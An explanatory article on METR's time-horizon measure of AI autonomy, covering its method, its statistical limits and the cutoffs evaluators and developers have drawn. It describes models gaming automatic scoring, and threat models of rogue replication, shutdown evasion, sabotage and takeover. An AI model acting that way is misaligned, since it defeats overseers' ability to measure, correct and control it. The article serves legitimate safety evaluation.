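# Which task length and success rate would signal dangerous AI autonomy

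## What is a task time horizon, and what is dangerous autonomy?

A task time horizon measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate. Length is the time a skilled person would need to do the task, so a system with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take such a person two hours. Evaluators, AI companies and forecasters use time horizons to judge how close AI systems are to acting on their own in ways that could do serious harm. This judgement requires a cutoff that combines a task length, such as a day or a month of human work, with a success rate, such as 50% or nearly 100%.

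The metric comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most capable AI models and whose staff split off from another AI safety organisation in 2023. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, philanthropies provide most of its money, and the big AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the metric in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and they credit the researcher Richard Ngo with the earlier idea of rating AI systems by human working time. They wanted a scale that would stay useful as models improved. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, co-author David Rein says that models do badly on an ordinary test set at first, then reach the top score, and researchers have to rely on intuition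 to compare results on one test set with results on the next. Using human working time let METR place models from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to the present on a single scale.

### How METR measures a horizon

To measure time horizons, Kwa and colleagues first assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, when the rules have to be inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulator with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours. The contractors who did the longer tasks worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems,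 with their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for success and speed.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully, an average that limits the influence of one very slow person. Kwa and colleagues excluded failed attempts because their payment scheme encouraged contractors to give up early and move on to easier paid work, but they warn that this probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because no human timings existed. METR (2026) later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, in a version called TH1.1. A further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

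Next the AI system attempts each task about eight times. It works through a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task produces a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. Reviewers also count an attempt as a failure if they find that the system gamed the scoring.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the system's success rate against the logarithm of human time:

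p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success on a task of length t, h₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h₅₀, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half. Fitting the curve means finding, for each system, the values of h₅₀ and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight, so that a dozen variants of one puzzle don't dominate the result. A post on modelling assumptions by METR (2026) uses the same curve with natural logarithms and a slope β, where b = β × ln 2. Base 2 is more convenient because b is then the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time task length doubles.

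Under the formula, a hypothetical system with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and b = 0.6 would succeed on about 77% of 1-hour tasks, which are two doublings below the horizon. Its success rate would fall to 35% on 8-hour tasks, one doubling above the horizon, and to 14% on 32-hour tasks, three doublings above. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by about 0.55, so going from 16 hours to 32 lowers the odds by the same proportion as going from 1 hour to 2. Success therefore declines gradually past the 4-hour horizon, and the system would still finish some tasks that take a person four full working days.

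A system with a 50% success rate at a given task length might succeed half the time at every task of that length, or always at half of them and never at the rest. METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that real systems fall in between. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest.

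### Whose hours, and hours of what

One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, defined the time horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI system can replace at a 50% success rate. The most common misreading is that it measures how long a system can run unattended. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take one well under two hours. A system can also run for a long time without having a long horizon. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that by late 2025 the AI company Anthropic was saying its model Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours. METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the same period, was 4 hours 49 minutes, which can be consistent with Anthropic's figure because the two measure different things.

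The word "serial" also means that separate short tasks can't be added together to make a long one. A thousand one-hour maths problems are not a thousand-hour task in METR's sense, because a thousand people could share them out and finish in an hour. The hours add up when later steps depend on earlier ones, as when someone debugs a complicated system and each repair exposes a fault they can understand only from what they have already tried.

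A time horizon also depends on which humans are timed. METR uses skilled contractors, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers with little or no prior context. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repair jobs from METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI systems' success rates were in line with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The range is rough because it comes from only a handful of jobs. But if the same ratio held generally, an eight-hour task on METR's scale would take an insider about half an hour to an hour and a half.

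In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin makes the related objection that METR's tasks are contrived and that the sample of humans behind the timings is very small and biased. The objection about the sample matters more for setting a cutoff than for comparing models. If the contractors were all slow by the same factor, every model's horizon would be longer by that factor, and comparisons between models would still hold. But a cutoff such as "one week" is an absolute length, so whether a model reaches it depends on how fast the timed humans work.

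Beyond a single day, working time also differs from calendar time. Kwa and colleagues count a month as about 167 hours, since people cannot work around the clock. A calendar month has about 720 hours, so confusing the two causes an error of more than a factor of four. For each unit of working time, the table gives the number of doublings from the previous unit and the success rate of the invented system with the 4-hour horizon.

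| Unit | Hours of human work | Doublings from the unit before | Success rate of the invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-day | 8 | – | 35% |
| Work-week | 40 | 2.3 | 12% |
| Work-month | about 167 | 2.1 | 4% |
| Work-year | about 2,000 | 3.6 | 0.5% |

The last three rows are only calculations. The longest task in the original suite takes 30 hours, so the suite has no data to constrain the curve at the lengths in those rows.

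### What counts as dangerous

Dangerous autonomy needs its own definition because AI systems do many harmless things on their own and can cause many kinds of harm without autonomy. METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, offers a usable one. In that report, METR is ultimately worried about AI takeover, in which AI systems disempower the world's governments and possibly kill large numbers of people. Because takeover seemed far off, the report examined two capabilities that would warrant concern sooner.

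One is AI R&D automation. METR sets the threshold at AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster than they would be without AI help, or that otherwise sets off a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating pace. The danger is indirect, because very capable systems could arrive before anyone is ready to secure or control them. If checking and correcting a piece of AI-written code takes an engineer more than a tenth of the time that writing it would have taken, the speed-up on that piece cannot reach tenfold, however good the AI is. METR concludes that a tenfold gain would probably require close to full automation of engineering, with very little oversight.

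Anthropic sets the line elsewhere, at AI that speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. A METR investigation published on 5 November 2026 found the company's models improving about twice as fast as a year before. Both figures measure the pace of progress, whereas METR's tenfold mark measures how much faster researchers work. Staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This is weak evidence that anyone has passed METR's mark, because the reports come from informal polls and interviews, and an earlier METR study found that open-source programmers were poor judges of how much AI had helped them.

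The other capability is rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of humans, and evades attempts to shut it down. It would have to do this against opposition, such as the law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams METR mentions. METR expects that a system would need to be robust and reliable at much more complex operations than 2025 models could manage.

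METR thought that without either capability the risk of takeover was likely to be low overall, but it allowed for other routes, including sabotage. An AI system working inside an AI company, or any institution that relies heavily on AI agents, could damage the institution's work, and if nobody noticed, people would be less able to prevent a takeover later. Such a system would not need to acquire computers and access first, because it already has them. METR had examined sabotage in its report on GPT-5, but it left most of the subject out in November 2025 because it was finding it hard to say which kinds of sabotage such an assessment should cover. That vagueness makes it difficult to attach a task length to the threat.

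Dangerous autonomy means that an AI system could carry out AI R&D automation, rogue replication or serious sabotage without humans directing the work or catching it in time. This definition concerns ability, so whether a system would try is a separate question, as is deliberate misuse by people, for instance to make biological weapons. METR's tasks relate fairly directly to these dangers. Rein told AXRP that METR concentrates on software, cybersecurity and AI research partly because its threat models depend on those skills, and partly because a computer can mark such tasks automatically.

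### Why a cutoff needs two numbers

A danger threshold needs both a task length and a success rate. The logistic curve never reaches zero, so every system has some success rate at every length. The invented system with the 4-hour horizon would complete week-long tasks 12% of the time. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes for a 50% success rate and about 30 minutes for 80%. A success rate also means little without a task length. Nobody was alarmed that GPT-4 scored 98% on METR's shortest tasks, which take people 30 seconds at most.

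Two systems with the same 50% horizon can still differ in slope, and so in how often they succeed at other task lengths. Suppose both have a 50% horizon of one work-week, but the first has b = 0.6 and the second has b = 1.2. On 5-hour tasks, the first succeeds 86% of the time and the second 97%. On tasks that take a work-month, the first succeeds 22% of the time and the second 8%. A company that wanted to take its engineers out of the loop would choose the second system, since it fails about a fifth as often on 5-hour tasks. The METR author writing in January 2026 notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. But for a harmful plan that takes a month of work and needs to succeed only once, the first system is nearly three times as likely to succeed on each attempt.

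## How long are the tasks that AI systems complete now, and how well can that be measured?

By spring 2026, the best AI systems that METR had measured could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person a day and a half to at least two working days. At an 80% success rate, the longest tasks were those that take a person about three hours. On these estimates, no model had reached a work-week cutoff. But the table below gives 95% confidence intervals for the two newest models, whose horizons are closest to the limits of the test, and both intervals are wide enough to include a work-week.

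| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | original | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | original | 2 h 42 min | about 30 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | TH1.1 | about 12 h (5–66 h) | about 1 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (spring 2026) | TH1.1 | at least 16 h (8.5–55 h) | 3 h 6 min |

All the values are METR's. A forum comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* gives the 80% figure for GPT-5, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Both Claude models come from Anthropic.

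The upper and lower halves of the table are not strictly comparable, because METR changed the test in between. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the move to TH1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. METR then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had already rated. GPT-5's estimate rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14 and a half hours to about 12, but the model's 80% value in the table dates from before the correction.

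### Why the top of the scale is blurred

METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the TH1.1 suite. To locate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that a system mostly completes and some that it mostly fails, and it is running out of tasks that the best systems fail. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. The original suite had few long tasks too. Most took contractors 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

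A rough calculation shows that five tasks can't narrow the estimate much. Suppose each takes 20 hours, and the success curve has a slope of b = 0.6, close to what the two horizons of Claude Mythos Preview imply. A system with a 50% horizon of 8.5 hours would then complete 1.6 of the five on average. With a horizon of 16 hours it would complete 2.3, and with one of 55 hours, 3.5. The bottom and top of the Mythos interval, about one work-day and well over a work-week, therefore differ by only about two completed tasks. Shorter tasks help a little, since the same curve has to fit them as well. But if a model passes nearly all of them, they barely constrain the curve for long tasks.

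Repeating the same tasks doesn't help much either. METR now makes six attempts at each task, which gives 30 attempts on the five longest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, checked how much new information the repeats add. If attempts were independent and had the chances of success that a logistic curve predicts, a model would get the same result every time on about 60% of tasks. The actual share was 83%. A second attempt mostly repeats the result of the first, so 30 attempts on five tasks provide much less information than 30 separate tasks would.

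In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about twice as high as the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objected to claims that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart. He argued that the model had outgrown the suite's tasks only at a 50% success rate, which he considers arbitrary, and that the suite still has plenty of room to measure progress at 80% and more at 95%. He is right that room remains. An 80% horizon of about three hours is well inside the range of the suite's tasks, so METR can still measure improvement at that success rate. This makes the suite useful for a cutoff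 that combines a high success rate with a short task, such as 80% at one work-day. The suite can't directly show whether a model meets a cutoff of 80% at one work-week, or 40 hours, because its longest task takes 30 hours.

### When the model cheats

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR assessed in June 2026, is missing from the table because its horizon depends on how METR treats attempts in which the model cheated. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours (well short of a work-week), 71 hours (close to two work-weeks) or more than 270 hours (over a month and a half of human work), depending on the treatment. METR did not consider these figures robust.

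Cheating here means gaming the scoring, for example by satisfying the automatic marker without doing the task. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious attempts and decide whether to change the score. Counting cheating as failure, as METR usually does, gives the lowest horizon, and counting it as success gives the highest.

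Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. If the attempt is scored as a success, the model gets credit for work it didn't do. Finding a hole in a scoring program can take real skill, but the time a human needs for the task doesn't measure how hard the hole was to find. Excluding cheating attempts avoids bias only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could do as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining attempts will make it look too capable.

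The way cheating is counted has such a large effect because the suite has so few long tasks. Reclassifying a handful of attempts can change the result on those tasks from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, and the fitted curve then extends far beyond the longest task in the suite. A horizon of 270 hours is nine times the length of that task. Such a figure mostly shows that METR can no longer set an upper bound on the model's time horizon, and it is poor evidence that the model can do a month and a half of work.

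### How sure are the human times?

Errors in the human times also cause errors in each horizon. Witkin criticizes METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of people, and the numbers support his point about size. Nguyen and Fithian report that people typically made about four attempts at a task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human time and used an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are especially scarce for long tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more have measured lengths. The task lengths that matter most for a cutoff are therefore mostly estimates.

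On the question of bias, METR describes the people it timed as professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) argued that the slope of the long-run trend was among the most important things to estimate. That is a fair answer to someone who doubts that models are improving quickly, but it is much less help in judging whether a model has reached a time horizon of one work-week.

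An independent check bears out both halves of this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable:

- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking into account the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
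- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

With an error of that last size, a measured 16 hours could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours, even with a perfect record of the model's successes and failures, because the uncertainty is in the unit of measurement. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones and could also distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data needed to do so.

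Failed attempts suggest that the published horizons are too short. But contractors work more slowly than a project's own maintainers, which suggests that the horizons are too long, at least when the comparison is with a company's own engineers. This second error matters more to an AI developer that wants to know whether a model can replace its staff. For a model working on unfamiliar systems from outside, a newcomer's time may be the better comparison.

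### Is every doubling the same size?

Time horizons appear on a logarithmic scale, so readers can count the doublings that remain before a cutoff. From 16 hours to a work-month is about 3.4 doublings. This count relies on an assumption built into METR's curve, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's public data, with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a flexible one:

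log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here p is again the chance of success on a task of length t. Each system has its own ability α, but all systems share the same β, which sets how strongly difficulty reduces success. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI systems. In METR's method, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required only that it never fall as tasks get longer. A second version of their model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and accounts for similarities between tasks from the same family.

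The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is on average hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

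The reason is that, in the simpler version of the model, the 50% horizon is the task length at which β f(log₂ t) equals α, so the same gain in ability moves the horizon further where f is flatter. Suppose that in some stretch f rises a quarter as fast as elsewhere. An improvement that would normally double the horizon would then double it four times, a sixteenfold increase. The stretch from 2 to 30 minutes covers almost four doublings, so if f is that flat there, a model could have crossed nearly all of it with one such improvement.

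To check that the extra flexibility was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from a model fitted to the other four. Both of their versions scored better on average than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new estimate fell outside METR's original 95% interval.

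Current models are far past that stretch, and the analysis gives no reason to think that AI progress as a whole has been an illusion. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted rescaled estimates of ability, α, instead of horizons, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. The chart seems to be good for comparing how capable systems are, but less accurate about how long a task each can do.

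The finding matters for cutoffs because it bears on extrapolation to longer tasks. Nobody predicted the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes from the tasks on either side of it, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to stay on the straight line. The curve might be flat again between two days and a month, for instance if a system that can keep a two-day project in order can also keep a month-long one in order. One ordinary improvement might then take a model across most of that range. The curve might instead be steep there, if month-long work requires an ability that two-day tasks never test, and the horizon could then stall for a long time. TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so its data can't be used to distinguish between these possibilities.

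### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgment

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, extends the scale with longer and more open-ended tasks from a new suite, TH2. Its title states that relevant capabilities are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure".

Some capabilities are still improving exponentially on tasks that can be checked automatically, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Results were weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which is part of its own staff's daily work, and the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, METR rates Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September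 2026, as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. That bar must be modest, since none of the designs was useful.

These results bear directly on AI R&D automation, because research involves choosing what to study and recognising a good result. A system could have a very long horizon on tasks with a clear right answer and still need a person to do both. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows some sign of this, reporting that the company's agents completed fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. But a rating such as "borderline above the bar" is not a success rate at a given task length, so nobody can place it on the time-horizon scale or compare it with a cutoff in weeks. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

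METR (2026) had already used a mixture of evidence in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release. It asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten business days of access for capability testing and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. Five hard tasks chosen for their relevance may be better evidence about research automation than two hundred software puzzles, though they can't support a precise estimate of the model's time horizon.

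### Crossing a cutoff before a test can show it

A work-week is longer than any task in TH1.1, but it lies inside the confidence intervals of both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026, METR could not statistically rule out that a publicly released model already had a 50% horizon of one work-week. The point estimates make this less likely than not, but that is weak reassurance because a cutoff for dangerous autonomy is meant to give warning. A work-month was still outside both intervals, though those intervals assume that the straight line continues.

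Suites with longer tasks can narrow the gap, but timing people on those tasks is slow and expensive. If four people each spend a work-month on one task, METR has to pay for 668 hours of skilled work, assuming that all of them finish. Twenty such tasks would need more than 13,000 hours, or nearly seven work-years, and AI developers would release new models in the meantime. Experts can estimate the lengths more quickly, but then where the cutoff falls depends on their guesses.

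Even when the tasks exist, measurements can be delayed. METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks and publication can come much later. It also says its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

It is also unclear what a time horizon of a month or more would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects of that length involve other people. METR asks whether a system with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. None of its tasks involve back-and-forth between the system and a person, and it concludes that the question has no right answer. The difference is decisive for dangerous autonomy because a system that needs a manager's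 corrections every week is still under some human control.

A developer or regulator that sets a cutoff at a week or a month has to decide which number triggers it. If the trigger is the point estimate, a model may pass the cutoff months before anyone can demonstrate that it has. If the trigger is the upper end of the confidence interval, Claude Opus 4.6 would already have triggered a one-week cutoff at a 50% success rate.

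## Which lines have evaluators and developers drawn?

METR proposed lines at task lengths of one hour in 2024 and 20 hours in 2025, and it judged both too low to be dangerous. Anthropic's safety policy included a task length in 2024, but its threshold for AI research is now a doubling of the pace of progress.

### How METR arrived at 20 hours

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max uses the model's time horizon to judge whether it is dangerous. METR also asked whether any model OpenAI was likely to build in the next six months would be dangerous, because an AI company can use a new model internally before outsiders have tested it. METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon, projected the trend forward, and compared the result with what automating AI R&D and rogue replication would require.

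The model's 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes had a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR looked for reasons the estimate might be too low. It found seven faulty or ambiguous tasks, and excluding them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Also counting cheating as success raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours, which METR still considered far from concerning. METR also graded by hand ten attempts at two software projects that it thought would take a person more than 20 hours, and all ten failed. The curve implied by the model's 50% and 80% horizons predicts one or two successes in ten attempts at that length, so the failures are consistent with the estimate but add little evidence.

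For the projection, METR resampled its data many times, each time estimating the model's horizon and the growth rate for OpenAI's models. It started every projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had already been using a similarly capable model for that long. For each future date it took the 97.5th percentile, a value that only one projection in 40 exceeded. For April 2026 this was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon. METR believed that most other ways of extrapolating the trend would stay below 20 hours, and it used 20 hours as its upper bound.

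A system at that bound would still fail more than half the time on longer projects, such as rebuilding a Flash video game just by interacting with it. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon unless reliability improved a lot, so systems would also fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. METR also thought the tests overstated the models' abilities. Agents that could solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In METR's early-2025 study of experienced open-source programmers, AI raised productivity little or not at all, even though models then had 50% horizons of about an hour. METR concluded that a tenfold speed-up of AI researchers was unlikely within six months and that rogue replication was very unlikely.

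Twenty hours is therefore a horizon that METR judged insufficient for either threat. METR did not try to estimate the horizon at which a system would become dangerous, which could be 40 hours or 2,000.

METR's conclusion also depended on the assumption that OpenAI would make no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power. METR relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, for example that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities. Its confidence in the 20-hour bound rested partly on confidential information. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR said that this review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

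### What was left of the argument by spring 2026

Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of at least 16 hours is longer than the 13 hours 25 minutes METR had projected as a near-worst case for April, and its confidence interval extends far past the 20-hour bound. The comparison is not exact, because the projection covered only OpenAI's models and used the older task suite. GPT-5's estimate rose by 56% when METR changed suites. If the projection and the bound rose by the same factor, they would be about 21 and 31 hours, both above Claude Mythos Preview's point estimate.

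Losing the upper limit did more damage, because a safety argument that relies on a model's horizon being below some level needs a measurement that can rule out higher values. METR could do this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it could not show that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was below 20 hours, or even below 50. The problem was already visible in the November report. To see how long a horizon the suite could register, METR scored a hypothetical "composite" agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks, so the suite could barely measure the level to which METR was projecting.

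The premise about reliability proved more accurate. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about three hours, close to a quarter of the projected 13 hours 25 minutes. That estimate implies that the model still failed more than a fifth of day-long tasks, as METR had expected.

The premise that real-world effects lag far behind test scores is now harder to defend. The Indian Express reports that AI agents were behind several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026, and METR itself concluded that autumn that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research substantially. But a hack is a much smaller feat than surviving for months while people try to shut the system down, and neither finding amounts to a tenfold speed-up of researchers. METR may well have been right that a 20-hour horizon is not enough, but by 2026 the argument for that depended much more on how often models failed than on the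 length of the tasks they could do.

### The lines of 2024

METR had drawn a much lower line in March 2024, in an example protocol for testing whether AI systems could carry out harmful tasks without humans being the bottleneck. The protocol sorted tasks by length into seven levels, from 1–4 minutes to 64–256 hours, with task lengths quadrupling at each level. One task at the top level was to find a weakness in a computer network, write a worm that exploits it, and turn the network into a botnet, a group of hijacked machines under one controller.

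Under the protocol, an evaluator averages the model's success rates at each level and adds the averages together to get a total, L. The horizon score in hours is then

H = 4^L / 60

For example, a model that succeeds at the first five levels 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the time has L = 3.34 and H of about 1.7 hours. If the success rate falls symmetrically around the midpoint, H is close to what METR now calls the 50% horizon.

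In two of METR's other hypothetical profiles, the model with the lower score is the more dangerous one for a long operation that needs only one success. The first model scores 8.2 hours. It completes 70% of tasks that take 4 to 16 hours and none that take longer. The second scores only 2.8 hours because it often fails at short tasks, but it completes 30% of tasks that take 16 to 64 hours and 20% of those that take 64 to 256 hours.

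METR wanted developers to set thresholds for particular actions, such as storing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy), releasing the model, or building a stronger version. To set a threshold, a developer would have to decide what chance of catastrophe is acceptable, estimate how likely an agent with a given score is to cause one, and allow for later improvements to the model. METR had no conversion from scores to precautions that it felt "able to defend". It offered only what it called a very conservative bound: if the score was below one hour, none of these actions was likely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even if the developer later scaled the model up fourfold.

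This reassurance lasted roughly a year, because the best models had horizons of about an hour by early 2025. Between March 2024 and November 2025, the level METR was willing to call insufficient rose from one hour to 20. It doubled about every four and a half months, roughly as fast as the models were improving. A sceptic could say that METR moved its line whenever models came near it. But METR had proposed the one-hour bound as a cautious starting point, when it knew little about how such agents would behave, and by late 2025 it had watched people use much stronger ones. In either case, a developer could not have used these levels as fixed danger thresholds.

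The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company plans to take as its models improve, also included a checkpoint at software tasks that take two to eight hours. Whether a model has reached that range depends heavily on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

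### Anthropic's doubling threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's current policy, and neither is a task length with a success rate. One is for a single model to be able to substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not seem close to this.

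The other way is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress. The company compares the pace with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must also be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, since hiring people or buying computers can speed up progress too. Finally, continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

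The policy distinguishes this from a doubling of researchers' productivity. A researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish, so productivity can rise by much more than the pace of progress. Besides the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, estimates for 2026 vary widely depending on what they count:

- Its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.
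- Kwa (2026), lead author of the paper that introduced time horizons, inferred from the same figure that researchers' effective output had more than doubled, provided that the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.
- A claim that AI made staff four times as productive drew a sceptical reply in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Taken literally, it would mean that AI helped as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed. The safety researcher who wrote the reply thought this very unlikely.

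Each of these figures is either well above a doubling or compatible with being above it, but none shows that the threshold has been met.

In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected that a staff survey had too small a sample and asked questions that were too coarse. By August, Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered further gains, and the company said it was less confident in its judgement, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic still said publicly that the speed-up was below a factor of two.

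The private version of the August report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

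### METR looks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 people and examining data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

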